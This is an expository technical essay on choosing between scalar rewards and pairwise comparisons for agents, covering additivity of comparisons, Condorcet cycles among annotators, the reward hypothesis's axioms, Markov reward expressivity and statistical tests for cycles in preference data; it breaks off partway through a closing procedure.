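# Scalar Reward and Pairwise Comparison as Decision Rules for Agents

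## Scoring options one at a time and comparing them in pairs

An agent can choose among options by scoring each one separately or by comparing them in pairs. Most of decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, takes the first approach, in which each option gets a number and the agent picks the option with the highest. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour through trial and feedback, usually does the same, with a reward as the number. In the second approach, a judge decides which of two options is better, and perhaps by how much, and a further rule turns the collected judgements into a choice. Tennis tournaments have to work this way because a player has no result without an opponent. Much of the training of language models also uses pairwise comparison, with people picking the better of two responses.

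Scoring options one at a time and comparing them in pairs often lead to the same choice. They are guaranteed to do so only if the comparisons satisfy an algebraic condition, and those of a group of sensible judges may not.

### Terms

A preference is a relation between two options: someone prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent. The options can be almost anything, but in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) they are mostly trajectories, sequences of states and actions such as a robot's path across a room. Because judges err, Wirth and colleagues attach a probability to each preference. The win probability of A against B is the chance that a randomly drawn judge, or one judge on a random occasion, prefers A. The margin is A's win probability minus B's, so if A's is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, the margin is 0.4.

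Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. A cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, violates transitivity.

Utility is a number that represents preference, with a higher number for the option the person prefers. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, such as a coin toss between A and B. In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its options, weighted by their probabilities. If A has utility 10 and B has utility 4, a fair coin toss between them has utility 7, and the person prefers it to a guaranteed option with utility 6.

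A scalar reward is a number given to an outcome or a step without reference to the alternatives. It is mathematically similar to utility, but utility summarises preferences that somebody already has, whereas a designer supplies a reward to produce behaviour. This behaviour takes the form of a policy, which is the agent's possibly random rule for choosing actions or responses in each situation.

### From scores to comparisons and back

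Each option a has a value V(a). The decision rule is to choose the option with the highest value, and only ties need a further rule.

A comparison function C(a, b) is positive when a is better and negative when b is better. Swapping the options changes its sign, so C(a, b) = -C(b, a). Raw judgements may lack this last property, for instance because a rater favours whichever option comes first, but replacing C(a, b) with (C(a, b) - C(b, a))/2 restores it. If a rater puts a ahead by 0.6 when a comes first, and b ahead by 0.2 when b comes first, the corrected comparison puts a ahead by (0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

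C gives a verdict on each pair of options, so three options produce three verdicts and ten produce forty-five. Choosing an option also requires a rule for combining these verdicts.

Subtracting scores turns any score V into a pairwise comparison, C(a, b) = V(a) - V(b). If a, b and c have values of 5, 3 and 2, then a leads b by 2, b leads c by 1, and a leads c by 3. The option with the highest value has a positive comparison with every other option, so choosing the option that beats all the rest is the same as choosing the one with the highest value.

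Going the other way takes more. The leads in the example add up along the chain, 2 + 1 = 3, and they have to, because the value of b cancels. A comparison that comes from a score therefore always satisfies

C(a, c) = C(a, b) + C(b, c).

This additivity condition is also sufficient. Pick any option r as a reference and define V(a) = C(a, r). By additivity, C(a, b) = C(a, r) + C(r, b), and since C(r, b) = -C(b, r), the right-hand side is V(a) - V(b). Choosing a different reference shifts every value by the same constant, so the differences stay the same. The additivity equation is named after the Russian mathematician D. M. Sincov, who studied it in 1903. Its most general solution is a difference between two values of a single function, as Sahoo (2009) recounts in *Stability of A Sincov Type Functional Equation*. Gronau (2014) reports in *Translation equation and Sincov's equation* that the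 logician Gottlob Frege had found this solution in 1874.

The condition is easier to apply to data when stated in terms of loops. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) add up the comparisons around each triple, C(a, b) + C(b, c) + C(c, a), and show that when the data cover every pair, a score exists if and only if all these sums are zero. Sahoo shows, as a step in a proof, that if no loop sum exceeds some small ε in size, the score built from comparisons with a reference option reproduces every comparison to within ε.

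Additivity is stricter than transitivity. If a judge ranks a over b over c but reports only +1 or -1, then C(a, b), C(b, c) and C(a, c) are all 1, whereas additivity would require C(a, c) to be 2. The judge is still transitive, and the scores 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the direction of every verdict, though not always its size. Jiang and colleagues note that with +1 and -1 data, the sum around a loop of three options can only be 1 or 3 in size, and that 3 indicates a cycle. An agent that only needs to know which option is better can tolerate a loop sum of size 1.

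Whether comparisons add up also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.7. The margins, meaning the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which is exactly additive. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning over the chance of losing, the same data give 0.405, 0.405 and 0.847, and the first two sum to only 0.810. The choice of unit matters because common rating systems assume one. Elo ratings, the single numbers used to rank chess players, predict win probabilities from rating differences. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that such ratings can reproduce a table of win probabilities only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triple.

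### Why a rater may prefer to compare

Even if a score exists, comparing two options can be easier than scoring one, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his AI control blog carried on Arbital. He imagined a user rating their approval of an agent's action between 0 and 1. He found this rating hard to give because it depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. "I often lack an absolute sense of how good an option is in isolation," he wrote. He found it much easier to say which of two actions is better, on a scale from -1 to 1.

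Christiano considered several ways to make individual ratings work. A rater could spread scores across the whole scale so that every important difference shows up. But the scores must then be sensitive enough to separate 0.80 from 0.81, or the agent has no incentive to make small improvements, and steady enough that 0.80 means the same thing hundreds of judgements later. These requirements conflict, and any noise in the separate scores carries over into the difference between them. An evaluator with unlimited time could instead work out everything the agent might have done and rate the action against those alternatives, which Christiano thought fine in principle but useless for real evaluators. In his own earlier scheme, a critic made a counterproposal, and the rating depended on how good the counterproposal was. Direct comparison achieves the same thing more simply. The application he considered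 most important was to train a model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and then to train an agent against that predictor.

Christiano was reporting an intuition, but psychologists have held a version of it since 1927, when L. L. Thurstone observed that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. Two experiments from 2026 tested the idea with experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate language-model answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers scored some answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points, and in other cases chose between two answers. The comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. The gap per judgement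 was much smaller, 0.669 against 0.542 on a measure of how often the better answer came out ahead. The experiment also compared pairwise choice with a checklist, which is narrower than a single overall score, and the researchers created the quality order themselves by varying the prompts.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of scoring against pairwise comparison. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions, once with scores from 1 to 5 and once in pairs. The experts agreed more on the ranking when they compared pairs, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for scores (1 means identical rankings). They made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalised the counts.

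Their study also showed a drawback of comparisons that follows from the algebra. Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, so they can rank fifty landscapes without showing whether the best one is any good, or how it compares with a figure painting it was never paired with. To put the ranking on a scale, Zhao and colleagues had to bring back the ratings on which experts agreed most closely. Similarly, an agent that learns only from comparisons can know that one plan is the best available without knowing whether all the plans are bad.

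### Twelve annotators and three responses

The additivity condition can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. In a small example, twelve annotators each rank a language model's three responses to the same request. Four rank them A, B, C from best to worst, five rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. The following table shows how many annotators prefer each response in each pair.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Win probability of the first | Margin |
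|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 | 7/12 | 1/6 |
| B against C | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 | 9/12 | 1/2 |
| C against A | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 | 8/12 | 1/3 |

Every annotator has a transitive ranking, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. No score can reproduce these preferences even roughly, because it would have to satisfy V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A), which is impossible. The margins around the loop sum to 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1, but additivity requires them to sum to 0.

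One might still try to score each response by its margin against a fixed baseline, which is the construction that works when additivity holds.

| Baseline | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | -1/6 | 1/3 | C |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | -1/2 | A |
| C | -1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | B |

Each baseline produces a different winner. A designer who settled on one of them for convenience would have picked the response along with it.

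Using more annotators, or more careful ones, may not remove the cycle. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles can be inherent in the data rather than a result of error or noise, and that a single person who judges by several criteria can run into one. The example also covers that case if we replace the twelve annotators with twelve criteria that one person weights equally. Cycles also occur without any human judgment, and Balduzzi and colleagues report one among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy-network version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of programs that included these three predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups.

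### Comparison as a game

Decision theory had a place for such preferences well before machine learning needed one. Peter Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982) replaces the utility of a single option with a function φ of two, which changes sign on swapping and extends to lotteries by averaging over both sides. For lotteries p and q,

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of options, and the person prefers p when the result is positive. With the annotators' margins as φ, a coin toss between A and B has a comparison of ½ × (-1/3) + ½ × ½ = 1/12 with C. The toss therefore beats C on average, although A alone loses to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory sits inside Fishburn's as a special case. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, spell out the link: add transitivity, and an axiom under which mixing both lotteries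 with the same third one never reverses a preference, and φ(p, q) collapses to u(p) - u(q).

Christiano reached the same mathematics through engineering. He proposed treating C as the payoff of a zero-sum game in which two players each name an option and C determines how much the first wins from the second. If C is a difference of scores, the best move is always to name the option with the highest V. In the annotators' cycle, any fixed choice loses to some reply, so a player has to randomise. The solution is then a minimax equilibrium, a lottery that no option beats on average (voting theorists call it a maximal lottery). Christiano pointed out that one learning system can play both sides, which makes the proposal a small change to existing training methods, and that those methods reach this equilibrium if they converge.

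He also gave a reason to be satisfied with the agent's resulting choices: no other option reliably outperforms one that the equilibrium ever selects. If x is such an option, then for every other option y, there is some third option against which x does better than y. In the example, C beats A, but A has a margin of 1/6 against B, while C has a margin of -1/2. The claim needs an exception for ties, since an exact copy of x does as well as x against every option.

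Christiano's view that the equilibrium remains acceptable for most purposes when the comparison C takes only the values 1 and -1 is more open to dispute. If the designer records only the majority's verdict on each pair, the three responses form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and B's nine-to-three lead over response C counts the same as A's seven-to-five lead over B. Even for the general rule, he thought only that the minimax equilibrium was the one solution that could be sensible given nothing but comparisons, and he added that this does not make it sensible.

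## Deciding whether a scalar reward can express the goal

If a single score can express the goal, the designer doesn't need equilibria or randomised choices, so it makes sense to look for a score first. Many reinforcement learning researchers assume that one always exists. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, under which every goal or purpose can be understood as an attempt to make the expected total of a scalar reward as large as possible.

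In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues asked which goals a scalar reward can express. They describe a goal as a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries of histories. A step-by-step reward can express such a goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the fifth concerns time.

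### Four axioms and a utility

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues contrast indifference between an apple and a banana, which satisfies the axiom, with having no preference at all between justice and mercy, which violates it. Someone who is indifferent between the fruits will take the apple if a coin is added to it, but someone who cannot compare justice with mercy may still be unable to choose after a slight improvement to either.

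The second axiom is transitivity, which the twelve annotators, taken as a group, break.

Under the independence axiom, a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble on A to a gamble on B if both gambles have the same chance of winning and pay the same thing otherwise. Many people violate this axiom. They choose a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both options are preceded by a 75% chance of getting nothing. The economist Maurice Allais published choices of this kind in 1953.

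The continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a fast delivery, B a slow one and C an injured pedestrian. A courier firm that refuses any risk of C, however small, for a faster delivery violates the axiom. It ranks every gamble with some chance of C below B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which it ranks above B.

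Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery by its average utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct it. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is that gamble's chance of the best outcome. If a customer finds a late parcel as good as a 90% chance of an on-time one and a 10% chance of a lost one, the late parcel has a utility of 0.9.

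### From whole histories to single steps

For an agent that acts many times, the outcomes are whole histories, and a utility for each history is not yet a reward for each step. There is a simple conversion. After each step t, pay the agent the amount by which t has changed the utility of the history h so far:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) - u(h).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, with utility starting at 0. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis therefore follows trivially from the four axioms if the reward can depend on the entire history.

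A reward that depends on the whole history is hard to use. Whoever supplies it must remember everything that has happened, and the agent has little to learn from because it rarely sees the same history twice. Twenty choices between two actions produce more than a million possible histories. Standard reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

The fifth axiom guarantees that a Markov reward is enough. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t be a step that comes before either of them. Bowling and colleagues require a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step, such that

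u(t, then A) - u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) - u(B)].

A shared first step t may shrink the difference between two futures, A and B, but may not reverse or enlarge it. "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" calls this condition temporal γ-indifference and states it in terms of preferences between lotteries, so it does not presuppose a utility. When γ(t) is 1, a coin toss between "t, then A" and B is exactly as good as one between "t, then B" and A, so the person does not mind which of the two futures t delays.

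To derive the reward, let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), where u(t), the utility of the step on its own, is its reward, and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. Repeating this for each later step turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result from a weaker condition, memorylessness, under which a shared past may strengthen a preference between two futures but never reverses it. For example, a courier who loads three parcels instead of one triples the value of arriving. Memoryless preferences therefore need two numbers per step, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. To get a plain sum of rewards, they replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the past changes neither the direction nor the strength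 of a preference between futures. This additivity concerns the steps of one history, unlike the additivity of comparisons around a loop. It implies that each part of a trajectory can be optimised separately, ignoring the parts already fixed, which a designer can check. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, additivity is equivalent to their own condition with γ(t) equal to 1 throughout.

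### A patrol in two rounds

A goal can satisfy the first four axioms and still fail the fifth. Suppose a security robot patrols twice a night, each time by the north or the south corridor, and its owner wants it to cover both. The histories north–south and south–north have a utility of 1, and north–north and south–south have a utility of 0. The first four axioms hold because the owner ranks lotteries by their average utility, which is the chance of covering both corridors.

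Rewarding each patrol separately does not work either, even if the rewards can differ between the two rounds. In round two, south must have a higher reward than north if the first patrol was northern, and a lower one if it was southern. A reward that depends only on the current round and corridor cannot meet both conditions. Discounting does not help, since it multiplies the difference between the two rewards by a factor that is never negative.

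In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a small environment with known dynamics, a designer can run this check before training.

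Whether a scalar reward can express the goal depends on how strictly the goal is read. Suppose the robot's owner wants at least one northern patrol, so only south–south is unacceptable. If the three acceptable histories must all score the same, north and south must earn the same reward in each round, so south–south ties with them. If the acceptable histories only have to outscore the unacceptable one, a point for each northern patrol is enough, giving scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Abel and colleagues use a similar case to prove that some tasks can be expressed only on the looser reading.

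Another of their counterexamples is less troubling. A designer accepts one policy and rejects another, though the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can separate them, because they produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good, and it is hard to think of a practical goal that this assumption would rule out.

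### Three failures with different remedies

The reward fails to express the patrol goal because it depends on too little of the history. Adding one bit to the robot's state to record which corridor it took first, and rewarding the second patrol if the robot takes the other corridor, makes the reward Markov again. Whether a reward is Markov depends on how the state is described, and *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) accordingly defines preferences with respect to a chosen state system. Pairwise comparison of single steps would not have helped, because whether north beats south in round two also depends on which corridor the robot took in round one.

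Other goals cannot be expressed as an expected value, no matter how much the agent remembers. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the example of making an event happen with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for a higher probability. Policies that succeed with probabilities 0, ½ and 1 have values of 0, 1 and 1, whereas an average over trajectories would put the middle policy halfway between the other two. The designer can still give each policy a number, but only by applying the threshold after taking the average.

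Limits on average harm behave the same way. Suppose a courier firm's van can drive fast, making 10 deliveries a day and drawing 4 complaints, or slowly, making 6 deliveries and drawing none. The firm wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most 2 complaints a day. Driving fast every day breaks the limit, so driving slowly every day is better. But tossing a coin each morning to choose between them averages 8 deliveries and 2 complaints, which is better still. This violates independence, which requires that if slow driving is better than fast driving, it is also better than a coin toss between the two. The firm can't fix this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each complaint. If the penalty is worth less than one delivery, always driving fast scores highest, and if it is worth more, always driving slowly does. If it is worth exactly one delivery, every mixture scores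 6, so the coin toss scores no higher than the alternatives.

Subramani and colleagues show that when one criterion always takes precedence over another, there may be no real-valued score that ranks policies correctly, even one that doesn't use averaging. A designer can still rank the policies by keeping a separate reward for each criterion and comparing those rewards in order of priority.

A goal can have more than one of these faults. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add another 0 or 1, aiming for a high average total and a low variance. If variance matters enough, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, for a total of exactly 1. They trace the failure to their fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. This makes the desired behaviour achievable, but the criterion also violates independence,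 so extra memory cannot turn it into an expected value. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet a coin toss between 1 and 0 is worth 0.5 - 4 × 0.25 = -0.5, which is worse than a certain 0.

All of these goals still rank policies from better to worse, but the annotators' cycle does not, and this is the failure that calls for pairwise comparison. Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen ways of specifying an objective, including Markov reward, logical formulas, multiple rewards and arbitrary scores for whole policies. For every pair, they worked out whether one could express every ranking the other could. All seventeen rank policies completely and transitively, so none can represent a cycle. Missing verdicts are less serious, since a designer can choose any reward that agrees with the verdicts people did give. That reward then also decides the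 pairs nobody judged.

The same study offers some support for staying with scores. In an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, if a designer ranks policies by the trajectories they produce and no trajectory score fits the ranking, the ranking must violate continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues wonder whether more expressive formalisms add much, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. The courier firm would benefit from a more expressive formalism, but it would also have to find a way to train the van with it. The study's comparison is limited because it mostly covers policies that depend only on the current state and assumes a constant discount.

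### Arguments for and against the reward hypothesis

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the shortest defence of scalar reward. If the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy based on the current state, then a reward of +1 for the policy's action and -1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. This works even for the patrol goal, if the owner chooses north first and south second.

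| Patrols | What the owner wants | +1/-1 reward for "north, then south" | Reward with memory of round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, south | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| South, north | 1 | -2 | 1 |
| North, north | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South, south | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trick makes a good policy optimal but misranks the others. South–north is as good as north–south to the owner, yet it has the lowest score in the table. This matters because training often stops short of the optimum, which is partly why Subramani and colleagues judge objectives by their full ranking of policies. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid world with a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, it treats an agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the start as equally suboptimal, though most designers would care about the difference.

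The trick also requires the designer to know the right policy in advance, which leaves the agent little to work out, and it covers only deterministic policies. The courier firm's best policy is to toss a coin, and the annotators' maximal lottery also randomises. No reward can make such a mixture the only optimum, because its average reward cannot exceed that of the best option in the mixture.

The opposing case appears in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They do not reject the reward hypothesis, and they credit it with organising much of the field's research. Their complaint is that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, often without asking whether it should. Against completeness, they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect,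 such as mass or length. Happiness and justice may be like that too. Against independence, they cite Allais. (They call the axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that social choice theorists use for a different condition.)

Much of the disagreement is about whether a violation is a mistake or part of the goal. Bowling and colleagues argue that inconsistent human behaviour does not count against the hypothesis, because how people express a goal is separate from how well they pursue it. This is a good reply about the $3,000 gamble, where some people would revise their choices after seeing how the two are related. It is weaker for the courier firm, which chose its limit deliberately. It hardly applies to the annotators, because each of them is consistent and has no error to correct. Bowling and colleagues defend transitivity by saying that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical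 preferences", but this assumes the goal belongs to one person with one standard.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates a goal's form from its meaning. A reward is the form, and the ranking of policies it produces is the meaning. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and two different rewards mean the same thing if they rank policies alike. Rewording a goal can accidentally change its meaning. In the paper's example, a runner wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Her best strategy is then to keep slowing down and speeding up again forever. To prevent this, she also needs a penalty for slowing down, sized so that the extra rewards and penalties cancel whenever she returns to the same time. This applies the loop-sum condition on comparisons to the steps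 of one agent.

Abel and Ho also list eleven ways of expressing goals and rate eight of them, including average reward, as more expressive than Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues find, more precisely, that average reward and Markov reward can each express rankings that the other cannot, because a long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only at the start. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms goals ought to satisfy.

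### Questions to ask of a goal

- Take two possible futures and change only what came before them. If your preference between them flips, add whatever flipped it to the agent's state. If it only becomes stronger or weaker, a discount or multiplier may be enough.
- Is a coin toss between two policies worth exactly the midpoint of their values? If not, look for a threshold, a limit or a penalty on variance, and state it separately from the reward.
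- Is there an outcome you would not risk at any probability, for any gain? If you would accept one chance in a billion, a large penalty will do. If you would not, you need a strict priority.
- Does it matter how the agent ranks imperfect policies? If so, work out the reward for a few near misses as well as for the best policy.
- Are there pairs that you decline to judge, even after a small improvement to one side? The reward will settle them anyway, so decide who should make that choice.
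- Does the goal combine the views of several people, or several standards? If so, collect verdicts on all three pairs among some sets of three options. If the preferences still run in a circle after everyone has reconsidered, no score will reproduce them.

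## Testing comparison data for cycles

A cycle in comparison data can come from a judge's error, so it does not prove that no score fits. One wrong verdict out of three can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle. Data without any cycles can also fail to fit a score.

### Cycles produced by chance

If a judge with no preferences flips a coin for each pair among three options, the verdicts can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so the judge produces a cycle in one triple out of four on average.

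Even a judge who works from a correct ranking will produce some cycles by making random mistakes. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and a judge picks the better option of each pair with probability q, independently each time. A cycle appears if the judge is wrong only about A and C, which has probability q²(1 - q), or right only about A and C, which has probability q(1 - q)². The total probability of a cycle is q(1 - q), so a judge who is right 90% of the time produces cycles in 9% of triples, and one who is right 75% of the time in 19%. A raw count of cycles therefore mostly reflects how hard the options are to tell apart.

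With more than three options, nobody has to go through the triples one by one. Jiang and colleagues cite a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith, which needs only each option's wins minus its losses, d. If judges have compared all n options once with each other, the number of cyclic triples is

n(n² - 1)/24 - (1/8) Σ d².

If five options each win twice and lose twice, 5 of the 10 triples are cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5 if coin flips decided each comparison. The chance that a coin-flipping judge produces at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of options, from 25% with three to 62.5% with four and 88% with five. A statement such as "40% of prompts have a cycle" therefore means little without the number of responses per prompt.

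The baseline also depends on how the data were produced. If every annotator ranks three options at random instead of flipping a coin for each pair, the majority verdicts of a large group form a cycle only about 9% of the time.

### Weak, strong and additive

Because judgments vary, tests of transitivity use win probabilities instead of single verdicts. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The three usual conditions set different minimum probabilities for A beating C.

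| Condition | General requirement | A against C in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least half the time | At least 0.5 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities | At least 0.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | The log-odds add up | Exactly 0.78 |

The last figure comes from multiplying the odds, 0.6/0.4 × 0.7/0.3 = 3.5, and converting the result to a probability, 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.78. Data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the win probability is a logistic function of the difference between two scores, also satisfy the other two conditions, but data can satisfy those conditions without fitting the model. Weak stochastic transitivity is enough to rule out a cycle of majorities, but it does not determine how large the majorities are.

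This gap can put the wrong option first, as *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows with three players. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and player 1 should rank first. But if all pairs play equally often, Elo ratings order the players by their average win probability, which is 0.55 for player 1 and 0.70 for player 2. Player 2 gets the higher rating, so the ratings predict the wrong winner when the two meet. If player 1 beats each opponent with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, this happens whenever δ is larger than 3γ - 1.

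Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v, and set the log-odds of i against j to v(i)v(j)[u(i) - u(j)]. As long as every consistency is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so the ratings still produce a ranking. A low consistency for player 1 explains its narrow wins over both opponents. They also tested the model on tables that mixed an Elo pattern with a cyclic one. They hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. When the mixture was three-quarters cyclic, the mean squared error was 0.063 for Elo and 0.012 for the two-number model.

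The results on human games depended on how much data each pair of players had. In more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players, the fitted model became fully transitive once Bertrand and colleagues kept only pairs with more than 80 games. For StarCraft II, a strategy game, the fitted model remained less transitive than for chess even with more than 200 games per pair. Most preference data sets contain far fewer than 80 comparisons of the same two options.

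### How many annotators the example needs

If n judges compare two options independently and a fraction p of them prefer the first, the standard error of p is √(p(1 - p)/n). For the twelve annotators and their three responses, this gives the following figures.

| Pair | Win probability | Standard error | Distance from ½, in standard errors | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 135 |
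| B against C | 0.75 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 12 |
| C against A | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 31 |

The last column gives the number of annotators at which ½ would be 1.96 standard errors from the win probability, the usual 95% threshold, if the win probabilities stayed the same. With twelve annotators, only B's lead over C passes. A cycle requires all three leads to be real, so the designer needs enough annotators for the closest pair, A and B, which is 135 here. With 135, a new sample would still miss the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of confirming A's lead over B, the designer needs about 280.

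If the question is what people in general prefer, the sample has to be 280 different people. Twelve annotators who judge each pair twenty times supply 240 judgements per pair, but the repeats only give a more precise estimate of what those twelve prefer.

The same twelve rankings are far too few to establish that the majority preference is cyclic, but they are enough to reject a score that reproduces the margins. To test for such a score, add up each annotator's verdicts around the loop, counting A over B, B over C and C over A as +1 each and their opposites as -1. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each total +1, and the other three possible rankings total -1. If the margins were differences of a score, the two kinds of ranking would be equally common in the population, and the chance of all twelve annotators being of the same kind would be 2/2¹², or 1 in 2,048. All twelve are of the first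 kind.

### Splitting the table into scores and a cycle

Few data sets fit a score exactly, so it helps to measure how far off they are. Jiang and colleagues use a method called Hodge decomposition to split any table of comparisons into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic remainder. The method uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the data, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.

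With three options and equal weights, we can separate the cyclic part from the score part by hand. The log-odds around the annotators' loop are ln(7/5) = 0.34, ln(9/3) = 1.10 and ln(8/4) = 0.69. They sum to 2.13, whereas log-odds derived from a score would sum to 0. Dividing the 2.13 evenly among the three pairs gives each a cyclic part of 0.71, and the rest of each pair's log-odds is its score part.

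| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.34 | -0.37 | 0.71 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| C over A | 0.69 | -0.02 | 0.71 |
| Sum of squares | 1.80 | 0.29 | 1.51 |

The squares of the score part and the cyclic part add up to the total, 0.29 + 1.51 = 1.80, because the score part sums to zero around the loop and the cyclic part is the same on every pair. The cyclic share is 1.51/1.80, or about 84%. It would be 86% with margins instead of log-odds, so the choice of unit makes little difference here.

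The score part corresponds to scores of -0.12 for A, 0.25 for B and -0.14 for C. Each is the sum of the option's log-odds against the other two, divided by three. These scores give the best least-squares fit to the log-odds, but they still rank B above A, even though seven of the twelve annotators preferred A to B.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Like the cycle count, this size should be compared with what chance would produce. There are n(n - 1)/2 pairs among n options, but the scores can vary in only n - 1 ways, because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Noise that affects every pair equally therefore puts, on average, 2/n of the sum of squares into the score part and the rest into the cyclic part. The expected cyclic share is a third for three options, so 84% is well above chance, but it is 80% for ten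 options, where 84% would be unremarkable.

If some pairs have not been compared, checking every triple can miss a cycle. Suppose judges compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and prefer the first each time. No three of the four options have all been compared with one another, so the cycle does not appear in any triple. The decomposition separates such long cycles from inconsistencies within triples. Jiang and colleagues use this separation to decide which parts of a ranking to trust. When nearly all the inconsistency lies within triples, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items is doubtful, but the 4th still belongs above the 60th.

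### A procedure

1. Collect every pair in both orders of presentation. If the verdict on a pair depends on the order, average the two and record the difference, since that pair will produce spurious cycles.
2. Compute the win probabilities with their standard errors, counting people and not judgements. A pair won 12 to 0 has infinite log-odds, and adding half a win to each side is a common repair.
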